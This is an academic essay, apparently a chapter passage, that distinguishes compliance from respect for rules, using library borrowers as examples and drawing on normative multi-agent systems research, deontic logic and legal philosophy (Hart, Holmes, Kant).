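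In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues describe a program that helps emergency teams during a flood, under a rule against evacuating people into an unsafe area. The program chooses plans based on its beliefs and assumes that its actions always succeed, so it judges violations by what it intends to bring about. This does not guarantee compliance. If the program relies on an hour-old report that a district is dry, it may send people into rising water without violating the rule according to its own beliefs.

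### Verdicts on the borrowers

| Borrower | Conduct | Complied? | Conformed on beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | returned on day 12 because of the rule | yes | yes |
| Ben | returned on day 12 by habit, unaware of the rule | yes | yes |
| Cem | returned on day 12 to avoid the charge | yes | yes |
| Dora | returned on day 16, believing it was day 14 | no | yes |
| Eli | never borrowed | yes, vacuously | yes, vacuously |

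Ben conforms on his beliefs even though he has no beliefs about the rule. He knows that the librarian stamped his slip, and the library's rules supply the rest of his obligation set.

Sileno, Boer and Van Engers, in *The institutional stance in agent-based simulations*, use a more demanding definition. They write that, from the agent's point of view, complying with an institution means having a representation of its current rules and facts, reasoning with it, and behaving accordingly. Ben has no such representation, so by their definition he does not comply. Their definition suits their purpose of simulating people who may have misunderstood an institution. It is less suitable here because it makes knowledge of the rules part of compliance, so one cannot ask what that knowledge adds.

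Dora's mistake must also be about a plain fact. Suppose she had read her stamp correctly but thought the library allowed sixteen days. On day 14 she would have known that it was day 14, and the obligation to return the book would have followed from the library's rules and her beliefs about the facts. By keeping the book, she would have failed to conform both on the facts and on her beliefs. Conformity on beliefs thus excuses mistakes about the facts but not mistakes about the rules. Courts often draw a similar line, although the two Doras may seem equally innocent.

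### Decisions taken and decisions not taken

The table covers only the decisions the borrowers actually made. A library can check these decisions from its records, and for most legal purposes they are the only ones that matter. But "all of an agent's decisions" can also mean everything its decision function would select, including in situations that never arose.

On this wider reading, Ben fails. If he had been in bed with a cold on day 12, his habit would have taken him back to the library on day 26. Cem also fails if the library's till could break down in a way that meant nobody had to pay. Ana may well pass, since the rule that motivates her would still apply in both situations.

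The wider reading has to specify which situations count. If every conceivable situation counted, including one in which a robber threatens to shoot somebody unless the borrower keeps the book, no borrower would pass. A natural limit is to count only situations the agent can reach from where it starts, but "reach" can be defined narrowly or broadly. In the narrow sense, a situation is reachable if the agent could get there by following its own decision function, given various things that chance and other people might do. In the broad sense, it is reachable if any actions open to the agent could lead there, including ones it would never choose.

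The two versions differ on the charge rule. Imagine a borrower who always returns her books on time but would refuse to pay if she were ever late. She satisfies the narrow version on this rule, because her own decisions keep her out of the situations in which she would owe anything. She fails the broad version, which also covers what she would do in those situations. The broad version seems more informative for a system like the library's, which has rules for people who have already broken one. But it depends on how an agent would behave after doing something it would never do, and for a person there may be no good answer to that. With a program, one can at least run the code from any starting point.

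### Forbidden transitions

*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) offers a simple model of compliance that makes reachability easy to picture. The world is a set of states, with arrows for the possible transitions between them, and each arrow is labelled with the agent who causes it. A normative system is the set of arrows it forbids. The only restriction is that every state must keep at least one lawful arrow leading out of it. An agent complies if it never takes a forbidden arrow.

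A drawing of the library with one borrower and one book needs four states, called Shelf, Out, Late and Debt. Suppose the library collects the late charge when the borrower returns the book. She starts at Shelf, where she can leave the book, which is an arrow from Shelf back to itself, or borrow it, which takes her to Out. From Out, she moves to Shelf if she returns the book by day 14 and to Late if she does not. From Late, she can return the book and pay, which takes her to Shelf, or return it without paying, which takes her to Debt. The only arrow from Debt takes her to Shelf when she pays. The normative system consists of two of these seven arrows, the one from Out to Late and the one from Late to Debt.

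Ana, Ben and Cem go from Shelf to Out and back to Shelf. Eli takes the loop at Shelf. Dora goes from Shelf to Out to Late to Shelf, taking one forbidden arrow. The drawing contains no beliefs or reasons, so it does not show that Dora made an honest mistake or that Ana, Ben and Cem are very different people. Ågotnes and colleagues also leave out penalties. They do not deny that real systems have them, but their results do not depend on them.

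The results concern what happens when only some agents comply. In the running example, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. The first needs the printer and a PC, the second the printer and a scanner, the third a scanner and a PC, and the fourth only a scanner. A rule requires anybody who holds everything she needs to give it all up at her next turn, and its aim is that everyone should repeatedly get what they need. If either of the people who need the printer ignores the rule, she can keep the printer for ever and the aim fails. If only those two comply, the aim can still fail, because the other two may keep both scanners. If one of the other two complies as well, the aim is safe even if the last person breaks the rule. She is still not complying, because an agent's compliance depends only on its own arrows, even though the system's success depends on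 everybody's.

In this model, "implementing" a normative system means deleting the forbidden arrows, which leaves no way to reach Late or Debt in the library diagram. Real libraries do something similar with e-books, which disappear from the borrower's device when the loan ends. The borrower "returns" an e-book on time whatever her decision function, because keeping it is not among the actions the function selects from.

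Deleting arrows can represent either a population that cannot break the rules or one that could but never does, and the resulting model doesn't show which. This doesn't matter if one only wants to know whether the system achieves its aim, but a model meant to describe the agents must keep the arrows they could have taken.

An agent's compliance is vacuous if the agent was never in a situation where an available action would have violated the rules. Eli's compliance is vacuous because no forbidden arrow leaves Shelf. The e-book reader's is vacuous in much the same way, since she has an obligation to return what she borrowed but no means of violating it. Ana, by contrast, spent twelve days at Out. Vacuous compliance is still compliance, and it would be absurd for the library to hold Eli's record against him. But his record is equally compatible with a decision function that would keep every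 book he borrowed.

### Histories and deadlines

Even if every decision complies, the history these decisions make up may leave an obligation unfulfilled. Suppose a borrower must return a library book by day 14. She posts it on day 12, but the mail van crashes into a river. Nothing about the van is settled when she posts the book, so her decision complies with her obligations. On day 14 nobody can reach the book, and the constrained output no longer requires her to return it. All her decisions comply, but the library does not get its book back on time.

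Postponement has a similar effect. The library's charge rule has no deadline, so a late borrower can decide each morning to pay some other day without ever doing anything inconsistent with paying eventually. If she goes on like this until she dies, she has not paid. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) uses a standard distinction that explains which rules have this problem. A maintenance obligation, such as keeping the book dry, must hold at every moment while it is in force, so any violation occurs at a particular moment. An achievement obligation, such as returning the book, only has to be fulfilled once while it is in force. A violation is clear when the deadline passes, but if there is no deadline, no finite stretch of behaviour can establish a violation.

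*A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, by van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), deals with whole histories. They start with an agent that already has a way of choosing actions, and add a mechanism that adapts those choices to whatever rules the agent has adopted. At each step, the agent takes an action it would have chosen anyway, if one satisfies the rules. If none does, it may take any other possible action that satisfies them, including waiting. If no possible action satisfies them, it stops.

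A history complies weakly with the rules if every step satisfies them, ignoring steps at which the agent has stopped. Every agent that uses this mechanism complies weakly with every set of rules, which suggests that weak compliance is not worth much. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot. The patient's family requires it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the doctor requires it to hold a device as soon as she asks. When the family comes in just as the doctor asks, the robot stops. It complies weakly, although it has neither left the room nor held the device.

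Strong compliance also takes stops into account. An agent complies strongly if it can generate at least one history and every step of every history it can generate satisfies the rules. Without the first condition, an agent that could not start without violating a rule would comply strongly with everything. Strong compliance is a version of compliance in all reachable situations, with "reachable" taken in the narrow sense because the histories are the agent's own.

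They prove that an agent complies strongly if and only if none of its histories contains a conflicted state. A state is conflicted if every way of continuing would require the agent to do something it cannot do, something another rule forbids, or two things at once. Some sets of rules are safe, meaning that they never produce such states. Rules that only forbid actions are always safe, since the agent can wait. Rules that require actions are safe if the agent can do what each rule requires whenever that rule applies, and no two of them ever apply together. An agent may also comply strongly with unsafe rules by avoiding the situations in which they apply, much as Eli does.

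Agents are allowed to wait because an agent that waits refrains from a forbidden action and carries on, whereas one that stops has run out of lawful options. In their 2013 version, van Riemsdijk and colleagues had no waiting action, and an agent that halted because the rules forbade everything it wanted to do could still comply strongly, as long as the rules did not also require it to do something. But waiting creates a loophole. One of their rules requires a search robot to report that it has finished with a room before it moves to another, and a robot that waits in the room for ever complies strongly with this rule. Excluding such behaviour requires rules that say something must eventually happen, and their framework leaves these out.

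People are worse off than programs in one respect, because deadlines pass even when they do nothing. Before the library ranked the two rules that conflicted in her case, the quarantined borrower could not comply strongly. If she did nothing, day 14 would pass and she would break the return rule. Yet the sceptical output gave her no obligation either way, so any decision about the book fitted her obligations and counted as compliance. Strong compliance is the better test of whether an agent can live under a set of rules without breaking any. But it would be perverse to use it to decide whether to blame the borrower, since nobody in her position could meet it.

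The mechanism also considers only the next step. If the rules do not mention travel, it will let a borrower fly to Peru with the book on day 13, and the conflict will appear only on day 14. The consistency test used above is stricter if the facts already establish that she has no way to return the book in time. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues avoided looking further ahead because it takes more computation.

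### Late payment

Under these definitions, Dora's payment does not restore her compliance. Keeping the book until midnight on day 14 did not conform to her obligations, and nothing she does later can change that. By paying, she fulfils a different obligation, the one set by the charge rule.

Many lawyers would still distinguish her from a late borrower who refuses to pay. Governatori does so by calling behaviour like hers weakly compliant (a sense unrelated to the care robot's weak compliance). In his view, if the agent has compensated for a violation, the situation is still legal, though less ideal than one without the violation.

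He also shows that compensating for a violation does not supply the permission that was missing. In an invented privacy act, an organisation may not collect personal information without a court order, but it has a defence if it destroys the information before looking at it. It may collect medical information only if it is permitted to collect personal information. Suppose an organisation with no court order collects both, then destroys the personal information unread. The act excuses the first violation, but the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so its collection of medical information remains a violation. Similarly, if the library let borrowers lend a book to a friend on any day when they were entitled to keep it, Dora's payment would not excuse her lending the book to her sister on day 15.

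Governatori used this case to argue that temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually" in which van Riemsdijk and colleagues write their rules, is unsuitable for norms. His formulas passed the organisation as compliant. In reply, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blamed the translation, which had rendered "permitted" as "will happen at some point". They gave formulas of their own that sort every possible history correctly into one of three classes. For the library, the same scheme would be:

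- fully compliant: the borrower is never late;
- weakly compliant: she is late at least once, and whenever she is late she pays then or afterwards;
- violating: at some point she is late and never pays from then on.

Their reply is convincing about sorting histories, which is all that compliance requires. But their formulas contain no permissions, and Governatori also wanted a logic that could express permissions in their own right.

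Governatori ties compensation to an actual violation, not merely to conduct that would normally be one. The library's charge rule still applied to the quarantined borrower after the quarantine rule took priority. If the charge were compensation in this sense, she would owe nothing, because she had not violated any rule.

A library could go further and replace its two rules with one requiring a borrower to return the book by day 14 or pay 1 for each day after that. Dora would then have complied fully. The library would collect the same money from the same people, but returning a book late and paying would be an option rather than a violation. Which kind of library Dora belongs to depends on its rules and cannot be determined from her conduct.

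Judging conformity becomes more complicated when failing to compensate for a violation triggers further obligations. A borrower who fails to pay the charge may lose her card, and if she keeps borrowing with a friend's card, she may have to see the head librarian. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Time and compensation mechanisms in checking legal compliance*, develop a logic for such chains of reparative obligations with time limits, on the grounds that fulfilling a later obligation often still counts as legally acceptable. Alechina and colleagues concede in a footnote that a real rule would also set a time limit for compensation. Without one, nobody could show during a late borrower's lifetime that she belonged in the violating class, because she might still pay.

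Their classification also doesn't match payments to books. If a borrower is late with a novel in March and an atlas in May, and pays once in June, then on both occasions she was late and paid afterwards, so the scheme counts her as weakly compliant. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) adds variables that store the time of an event, so that a formula can tie each violation to its own deadline and repair. The June payment can then settle the debt for the atlas and leave the one for the novel outstanding.

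## What must be true of an agent that respects the system?

The definition of compliance treats Ana, Ben and Cem alike, but a definition of respect has to distinguish Ana from Ben, who had never heard of the rule. Nobody seems to have published such a definition in terms of belief sets, obligation sets and decision functions. The closest formal work is on software agents. *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, describes an agent that has adopted some of its society's norms. An adopted norm is active when the agent believes that its conditions hold and that no exception applies. The agent then sorts its active norms into those it intends to follow and those it rejects.

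This suggests that an agent respects a system if it has adopted all the system's norms and never rejects an active one. But López y López and colleagues also describe a "pressured" agent, which follows a norm only if the punishment for breaking it would damage more important goals than following the norm would. If every punishment is severe enough, the pressured agent never rejects a norm. By this definition it would then respect the system, and so would the watched driver in a town with a police car at every junction.

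Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, gives a less formal account that rules this out. He argues that a norm calls for a certain attitude as well as certain behaviour, so accidental conformity does not satisfy it. Suppose a pregnant woman on a bus thinks she has a right to another passenger's seat. If he gets up because the bus has reached his stop, because he pities her, or because she offered him two dollars, she can sit down, but he has not acknowledged her right.

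Together, these two accounts provide most of what a definition of respect needs. The reconstruction below has four conditions, and a counterexample shows why each is necessary.

### Recognition

If compliance were enough for respect, Ben would respect a rule he has never heard of. So an agent that respects N must at least see its situation as N classifies it. Let K(w) be what the agent takes to be the case in situation w, described in N's own terms, such as "loan". Let Q(w) be the obligations that the agent takes N to impose on it in w. An obligation bears on a choice if at least one of the available actions would fail to fit it. Then an agent recognises N in w if, for the obligations that bear on its choice,

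- K(w) agrees with B(F(w)) about the institutional facts on which they rest, and
- Q(w) agrees with O(F(w)) about the obligations themselves.

Both comparisons start from F(w), the plain facts as the agent takes them to be, so Dora can misread the date on her stamp and still recognise the library's rules. Only obligations that bear on the choice count, so the agent need not have worked out every remote consequence of its beliefs.

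The first comparison matters because systems often give ordinary words their own meanings. Neufeld notes that constitutive rules can define even concepts like "safety" and "benevolence" within a particular system. If a highway code defines when a right turn is safe, a driver who turns whenever it feels safe to him is following a different rule, even if he usually turns when everyone else does.

In the second comparison, the other Dora read her stamp correctly but thought the library allowed sixteen days, so she is wrong about the obligation the library imposes. On day 14 she therefore does not recognise N, and on this definition she cannot respect it. She does respect the system she thinks the library has, which is N with a longer deadline. It is still natural to call her respectful, in the sense that she respects the library's authority to set a deadline rather than the deadline it set.

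Recognising a norm does not imply any particular attitude towards it. As Castelfranchi points out, people can recognise a norm as a norm even while they disobey it. Burglars, for example, generally know which things belong to other people.

### Acceptance

A person can have a complete and accurate Q(w) without taking any of it to bind her, which is why Raz's detached statements are possible. An anarchist lawyer, for example, may know exactly what the law requires of her and even speak from the point of view of someone who accepts it, as the Catholic did when he advised his Orthodox Jewish friend. *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues) allows for the same combination in software. An agent of this kind may accept that an obligation exists without holding that obligations should be fulfilled, and may still fulfil it because the consequences of a violation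 would be too severe.

Let A(w) be the obligations the agent counts as its own in w, whatever their source. An agent accepts N in w if every obligation in O(F(w)) that bears on its choice is also in A(w). Acceptance changes only A(w) because, as Castelfranchi puts it, we can refuse to do the action but cannot cancel the duty.

Hart's account of the internal point of view is the most influential attempt to explain what it means to count an obligation as one's own. Hart held that a society has a rule when its members mostly behave in a certain way and treat that behaviour as a standard for everybody. They criticise people who depart from it, including themselves, and regard such criticism as justified. An outsider who noticed only that cars tend to stop at red lights could predict the traffic quite well, but he would miss that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop.

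Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, argues that Hart's account is both too wide and too narrow. It is too wide because it describes the attitude too generally. Suppose people in a rainy town usually carry umbrellas, tell anyone who gets soaked that he ought to have brought one, and think such remarks fair. Hart's description seems to fit them, but they may have no rule about umbrellas, only advice that everybody accepts. The account is too narrow because, according to Perry, a society can have a rule without the regular behaviour. Everyone in an office might accept a rule that people must wash their own cups and still leave them dirty in the sink.

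Perry asks when a society has a rule, not when one person respects it, but both of his objections matter here. If the first is right, we cannot tell that someone accepts a rule just because they criticize people who break it. A borrower may scold people who return books late because they keep other readers waiting, without thinking about the library's rule. If the second is right, acceptance and conformity must be separate conditions, because either can occur without the other.

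Perry replaces Hart's attitude with one that philosophers of action call acceptance. Accepting a proposition in this sense means simulating belief in it, whether or not one believes it. A juror who privately thinks the defendant guilty can still reason from the premise that he is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. Likewise, Ana can accept that she ought to return the book by day 14 while thinking that three weeks would be more sensible, or having no opinion about whether libraries can really oblige anybody to do anything. When she plans her week, she treats returning the book as something she has to do.

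This also keeps acceptance separate from moral approval. Kaplan observes that most legal philosophers of the last two centuries have thought that law has moral normativity, prudential normativity, or none. The definition of acceptance should not build in that choice, because people accept many rules, such as those of punctuation, that they have never assessed morally and that do little for their interests.

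Computer scientists need something more mechanical. Rosaria Conte, Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum proposed a model of how a norm comes to guide an autonomous agent, and Castelfranchi sets out the ideal path in six steps:

1. The agent recognises the norm as a norm.
2. It works out whether the norm concerns it.
3. It accepts the norm by forming a goal that corresponds to it.
4. It decides whether to comply.
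5. It can prescribe the norm to others who are subject to it.
6. It can monitor their behaviour and react to it.

The third step relies on what Castelfranchi calls goal adoption. X adopts a goal of Y's if X comes to have that goal because X believes Y has it, and keeps it only as long as X believes this. For a norm, the goal applies to a whole class of people. Ana believes that the library wants every borrower to return books by day 14, and that she is a borrower, so she forms the goal of returning hers. If she learned that the library had abolished the deadline, this goal would lapse, although she might have other reasons for taking the book back.

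The program that Dignum and colleagues describe shows the difference between recognising an obligation and accepting it. It works from beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) and keeps a queue of events that call for a response. When the condition of an obligation becomes true, a "deontic event" joins the queue. The agent's response depends on its plans. An agent that wants to fulfil its obligations has a plan for doing whatever the obligation requires, while an unscrupulous agent may have a plan for leaving the country. Both agents have recognised the obligation, but only the first has accepted it.

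The definition of respect is better without Castelfranchi's fifth and sixth steps, which would require an interest in what other people do. Castelfranchi thinks that someone who has adopted a norm as a goal for the whole class will be disappointed when others break it, and Hart's emphasis on criticism supports a similar view. A society probably does need some members who complain. But if Ana is too shy to complain, or thinks other people's books are none of her business, that hardly shows that she lacks respect for the rule.

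Castelfranchi is also stricter than Hart about reasons. He says that people should ideally obey a norm because they recognise the authority behind it, and not out of friendship, fear or even agreement with its content. Hart allowed people to accept rules for many reasons, including tradition and the mere wish to do as others do. The condition above follows Hart, since it depends on whether an obligation is in A(w), not on why it is there. It still excludes Cem, who sees returning the book only as a way to avoid the charge, not as an obligation of his own.

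### Conformity on beliefs

On the evening of day 14, a borrower knows that the book she is reading is due and thinks she ought to return it before midnight, but she goes on reading. She recognises and accepts the rule, but in this situation she does not respect it. The third condition is therefore conformity on beliefs, which requires that d(w) fits O(F(w)).

Dora's case is the reason to require this rather than compliance. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, sorts agents into four classes by whether they comply with a norm and whether they are committed to it. One class contains agents that violate a norm to which they are committed. He calls compliance without any commitment "mere conformance". He takes his idea of commitment from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who requires a readiness to criticise oneself or accept criticism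 for falling short, and to try to do better. Dora paid without arguing when the librarian showed her the mistake, which is some evidence of that readiness. Bilgrami also denies that a commitment is a disposition, even a disposition to acquire dispositions. Someone may be prone to become addicted to a drug without thinking that he ought to take it. For the same reason, Ben's Saturday habit would not commit him to the return rule, however firm it was.

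The thriller reader may also have a commitment in Bilgrami's sense, if she scolds herself in the morning. Commitment therefore corresponds to acceptance, and respect as defined here requires more. Some people would say that she respects the rule but fails to live up to it, which is reasonable after one late book but much less so if she is late every month and always sorry.

### Dependence

A monk has vowed to return whatever he borrows within fourteen days, and he knows the library's rule. The obligation to return the book by day 14 is in O(F(w)), and because of the vow it is also in A(w). He returns the book on day 14. He meets every condition so far, since acceptance depends only on the contents of the two sets, not on where the obligation in A(w) came from. But if the library had allowed only ten days, he would still have kept the book for fourteen. He respects his vow, and he complies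 with the library's rule only because its deadline happens to fit that vow.

The fourth condition asks what the agent would have done if the rules had been different. Let V(N) be the set of systems that N's own procedures could validly have produced in place of N, for instance by a decision of the head librarian. For each system N′ in V(N), let O′(F(w)) be the obligations that N′ detaches from the agent's beliefs. Let d′(w) be what the agent would do in w if N′ were in force and the agent knew N′ as well as it now knows N. Then the agent's decision in w depends on N if

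- V(N) contains at least one system whose obligations d(w) would not fit, and
- for every such N′, d′(w) fits O′(F(w)).

In other words, if N had validly required something else, the agent would have done that instead. The clause about knowledge is there because nobody could expect an agent like Ana to follow a deadline that the library had changed in secret. Ben still fails the condition with this clause included. He has never heard of the actual deadline, so he would not have heard of a ten-day one either, and he would still have come in on day 12.

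The condition concerns what would have happened if N had required something different, not if N had required nothing. Ana may also return books out of consideration for other readers, so she might still return them on day 12 if the library abolished its deadline, and this would not show disrespect for its rules. A better test is a case where the library is closing for repairs and requires borrowers to keep their books until day 20. If Ana respects the library's rules, she will keep hers until then.

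Dignum and colleagues suggest a different test, which keeps the rule but removes the other motive for conforming. In their example, an organisation's employees all start work at nine. This may be merely a fact about them, perhaps because most take their children to school first. If it is a norm, they will still start at nine during the school holidays. The test is useful, but it needs no separate condition, because the holidays are just further situations in which the agent has to conform.

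Recognition is still needed once dependence is in place, as a variation on another of Castelfranchi's examples shows. A mother wants her child to brush his teeth because it prevents decay, and the child brushes them because she wants him to. Suppose she also tells him when to return his library books, always following the library's rules, and he feels bound to do as she says. The obligation is in his A(w), he conforms, and if the deadline changed, his decisions would change with it. But he doesn't know that libraries have deadlines, so he is respecting his mother rather than the library's rules.

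The agent described in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* is harder to classify. It discards every act that the norms forbid and chooses whichever remaining act leads to the best outcome. It conforms by design, and if someone replaced its norms, it would conform to the new ones. Dignum and colleagues object to filters of this kind because an agent that uses one obeys whenever it can, whereas they want obedience to be a decision. Castelfranchi similarly denies that a hardwired inability to act otherwise amounts to following a norm. Still, the agent's own procedure for choosing excludes the forbidden acts, which remain physically possible, unlike in the case of the e-book that vanishes from the reader's device. If counting an obligation as one's own only means treating it as settled when one decides, this agent accepts its norms and meets all four conditions. Anyone who thinks that respect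 requires the ability to decide against a rule would have to add that ability as a fifth condition.

Conditions about what would have happened also have a weakness familiar from other areas of philosophy. Suppose Ana's brother hates changes to the household routine and would have talked her into keeping to the old day if the library had moved the deadline. The library didn't move it, so he said nothing, and only the rule influenced her decision. Yet the fourth condition fails, because she would have followed her brother if the deadline had been different. We can exclude him by supposing that nothing affects d′(w) unless it also played a part in d(w). But the condition then depends on what actually led to her decision, which is what it was supposed to explain. Perhaps we should regard the fourth condition as a good test of whether the agent acted because of the rules, and not as an analysis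 of "because".

### The five borrowers

An agent respects N over a range of situations if all four conditions hold in every situation and N's obligations bear on what the agent does in at least some of them. We assume that Dora monitored the date because she considered the deadline binding on her.

| Borrower | Recognises | Accepts | Conforms on beliefs | Depends | Respects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
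| Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Cem | yes | no | yes | only if it pays | no |
| Dora | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Eli | unknown | unknown | vacuously | unknown | undetermined |

We require that some obligations bear on the choice because of cases like Eli's. He has no loans, so he has no obligations under the return rule, and without this requirement he would vacuously accept all of them. Vacuous compliance is harmless, but vacuous respect would be absurd, because it would attribute an attitude to Eli merely because he doesn't use the library. Perhaps he never borrows because he knows he loses things and thinks it would be wrong to keep a library's book, or perhaps he buys his books because he thinks the rules are ridiculous. To find out whether he respects the rules, we would have to consider what he would do with a loan, and his story doesn't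 settle that.

Neither respect nor compliance entails the other. On day 14 Dora met all four conditions for respect but broke the return rule, and Ben complied but met only one of the conditions.

To derive compliance from respect, we must also assume that the agent's beliefs agree with the true facts on everything the rules mention. Respect includes conformity on beliefs, which coincides with compliance when F(w) and T(w) agree on those matters. If they agree in every situation in the range, the agent complies throughout. The argument doesn't use recognition, acceptance or dependence. If Dora has the date wrong, she can return the book late however sincerely she accepts the deadline.

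Respect is compatible with honest mistakes like Dora's, but not with deliberate ignorance. Suppose a borrower covers up the stamp and avoids calendars so that she never believes the book is due. She would conform on her beliefs indefinitely, but she does not seem to meet the requirement of acceptance. The obligation is to return the book by day 14, not by the time she believes day 14 has come. Someone who has adopted that goal has a reason to find out what day it is, and a person who takes trouble not to find out does not seem to have adopted it.

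### An atrocious amendment

Suppose the government gives the head librarian the power to require borrowers to report any neighbour who reads banned books, and the police shoot anyone who is reported. Ana would refuse to report anyone. The library's procedures could now validly produce a system with this rule, so that system is in V(N) and the fourth condition fails. The conditions therefore imply that Ana does not respect the library's present rules, which concern stamps and deadlines, because of what she would do under a rule that nobody has yet proposed. This result is wrong, since her refusal would be to her credit and has nothing to do with why she returned her book on day 12.

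Denying that the amendment would be valid solves the problem only for some systems. After the Second World War, the German jurist Gustav Radbruch argued that an extremely unjust statute is not law at all. Maranhão and Sartor (2021) represent three versions of his formula in an input/output framework that contains rules about values, concepts and obligations. They intend their definition of a normative system to be compatible with different views about law and morality. If N includes such a formula, the reporting rule is not in V(N), and Ana's refusal does not count against her. But many systems contain no such formula, and on many theories of law an extremely unjust statute can be valid. It would be odd if Ana's respect for the deadline depended on whether the library's constitution had a clause about extreme injustice.

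Another way is to limit the alternatives by their content. In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini argues that norms which rest on people's commitments place moral demands on us because we owe those people respect as agents, but only as long as the norms do not conflict with morality. She is asking when we ought to follow a norm, not whether somebody respects it, but her limit could be used here too. Let L be the set of systems in V(N) that contain no immoral requirements, and let the fourth condition apply only to systems in L. Ana then meets the condition, since she would follow any deadline, charge or closing time the library might choose, reasonable or not.

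Agents could instead set their own limits, so that L contains whatever the agent in question does not consider wrong. This would be kinder to a conscientious objector who is mistaken about morality, but a borrower who regarded every inconvenient rule as a moral outrage could break those rules and still count as respecting the library's system. Castelfranchi says that the subject of a norm has to obey even if she disagrees about its purpose or does not understand it. He goes too far if this covers atrocities. But if L contained only rules that the agent would have chosen for herself, her decisions would depend on her own judgement about loans and not on the library's. Whoever sets the limits, L has to include some rules that she thinks foolish and would follow anyway.

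The fourth condition is therefore too strong as first stated and should be restricted to L. Respect then depends on a limit that the formal apparatus does not supply. If the reporting rule did come into force and Ana refused to obey it, she would not respect the new system on that point, and the definition does not imply that she should.

### Partial respect

Most people respect some of a system's rules and not others. A driver may stop at every red light because the code requires it, yet treat the speed limit as optional. The four conditions apply to individual rules as well as to whole systems if one counts only the obligations that come from those rules and applies the fourth condition only to changes in them. One can also restrict the situations, and say that somebody respects the library's rules except during examinations. Neither restriction yields a single scale of respect. If one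 borrower respects the deadline but not the silence rule, and another does the reverse, there may be no answer to which of them respects the library's rules more.

Respect for a single rule can also be more or less robust. Fleig-Goldstein proposes a measure for commitments based on what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to keep doing as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when one's internal limitations change. Suppose Ana's memory gets worse and she starts writing due dates on the kitchen calendar. Ben has no such arrangement, and if he began to forget his Saturday visits, the books would stay at home. Fleig-Goldstein describes the strength of a commitment by the limitations under which the agent can no longer adapt. He claims that the capacity is necessary and sufficient for having a commitment, and he offers it as a test for artificial systems as well as people and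 animals. It seems a sensible way to compare degrees of commitment, provided one knows what the agent is committed to, since Cem might also buy a calendar because he is committed to avoiding charges.

The hardest cases involve a conflicting obligation. On the evening of day 14, Ana is on her way to the library when her neighbour collapses, and she drives him to hospital instead. She knows that the book is due and has not returned it by midnight, so she does not conform on her beliefs. By the current definition, she fails to respect the return rule in that situation, as does the borrower who wanted to finish her thriller.

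Acceptance can explain part of the difference between Ana and the thriller reader. Dignum and colleagues require obligations from the same source to be consistent, but they allow obligations from different sources to conflict, so an agent may owe one thing to Bill and the opposite to Chris. Ana's A(w) can likewise contain both the obligation to return the book and an obligation to help her neighbour. She still accepts the first. The thriller reader has no competing obligation, only a wish to know how the story ends. A weaker version of the third condition would therefore allow a violation when the agent cannot fulfil both the obligation and a more important one that it also accepts. Most decent people treat library rules this way, but someone has to judge which obligations are more important, and the library might rank them differently from Ana.

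What Ana does after breaking the rule also matters. If she telephones the library from the hospital and pays the charge in the morning, she is treating the rule as one that still applies to her. In another of Dignum and colleagues' examples, Al has an obligation to do a task for Bob, and a norm requires him to tell Bob if he does not intend to do it. That norm applies only once Al has decided not to do the task, but the prospect of having to tell Bob may affect his decision.

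## Does an agent respect rules that it follows only for fear of sanctions or for gain?

Cem returned his library book on day 12 because he did not want to pay the late charge. He reads slowly, and keeping the book for five days past the deadline would be worth 3 to him. The librarian might charge him 5 for those days, and he puts the probability of that at q. Returning the book late is then worth 3 − 5q to him on average, and returning it on time is worth 0, so he complies if q is above 0.6. In general, an agent like Cem that gains g from a violation and risks a sanction of s complies when q is greater than g/s.

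Rewards work the same way. If the library gave punctual borrowers a voucher worth b, Cem would lose it by being late, so he would comply when b + 5q is greater than 3. If the voucher were worth 4, he would return the book on time even if the librarian never charged anybody.

Neither formula contains a term for the rule itself. To see what difference this makes, imagine that the library abolishes its deadline but nobody tells the billing computer, which goes on sending charges that borrowers cannot get out of. Cem would behave as follows:

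| | Charge likely (q above 0.6) | No charge |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in force | returns by day 14 | keeps the book |
| Deadline abolished | returns by day 14 | keeps the book |

The two rows are identical, so Cem's decision depends on the charge and not on the rule. In practice the charge and the rule usually coincide, which is why he has a good record.

This is also why he met the dependence condition only when doing so benefited him. If the library moved its deadline to day 10, he would follow the new deadline as long as the library enforced it well enough. If the library could reliably enforce every rule it might adopt, Cem's decisions would depend on its rules just as Ana's do. He would also recognise the rules and conform to them, so he would differ from Ana only in not accepting them. The case for denying that Cem respects the rules therefore rests mainly on acceptance, and it matters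 what acceptance adds to a sufficiently reliable fear.

### The bad man and the shopkeeper

In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to view it as a bad man would. To the bad man, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes offered this view as a way to study law without confusing it with morality, and he did not recommend living by it.

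Cem might resemble the bad man in either of two ways. He might believe that he has an obligation to return the book, and not care. Or he might believe, with Holmes, that "obligation" is only a name for the likely charge. If he then learned that the librarian is too shy to ask for money, he would conclude that he has no obligation. He would be wrong about what the library requires, so he would lack recognition as well as acceptance. Hart objected to theories of this kind because officials do not use rules to predict their own behaviour. A librarian charges a late borrower because the borrower broke the rule, so the rule must be more than a forecast of charges.

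Kant drew a similar contrast within morality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. Cem's relation to the deadline is much the same.

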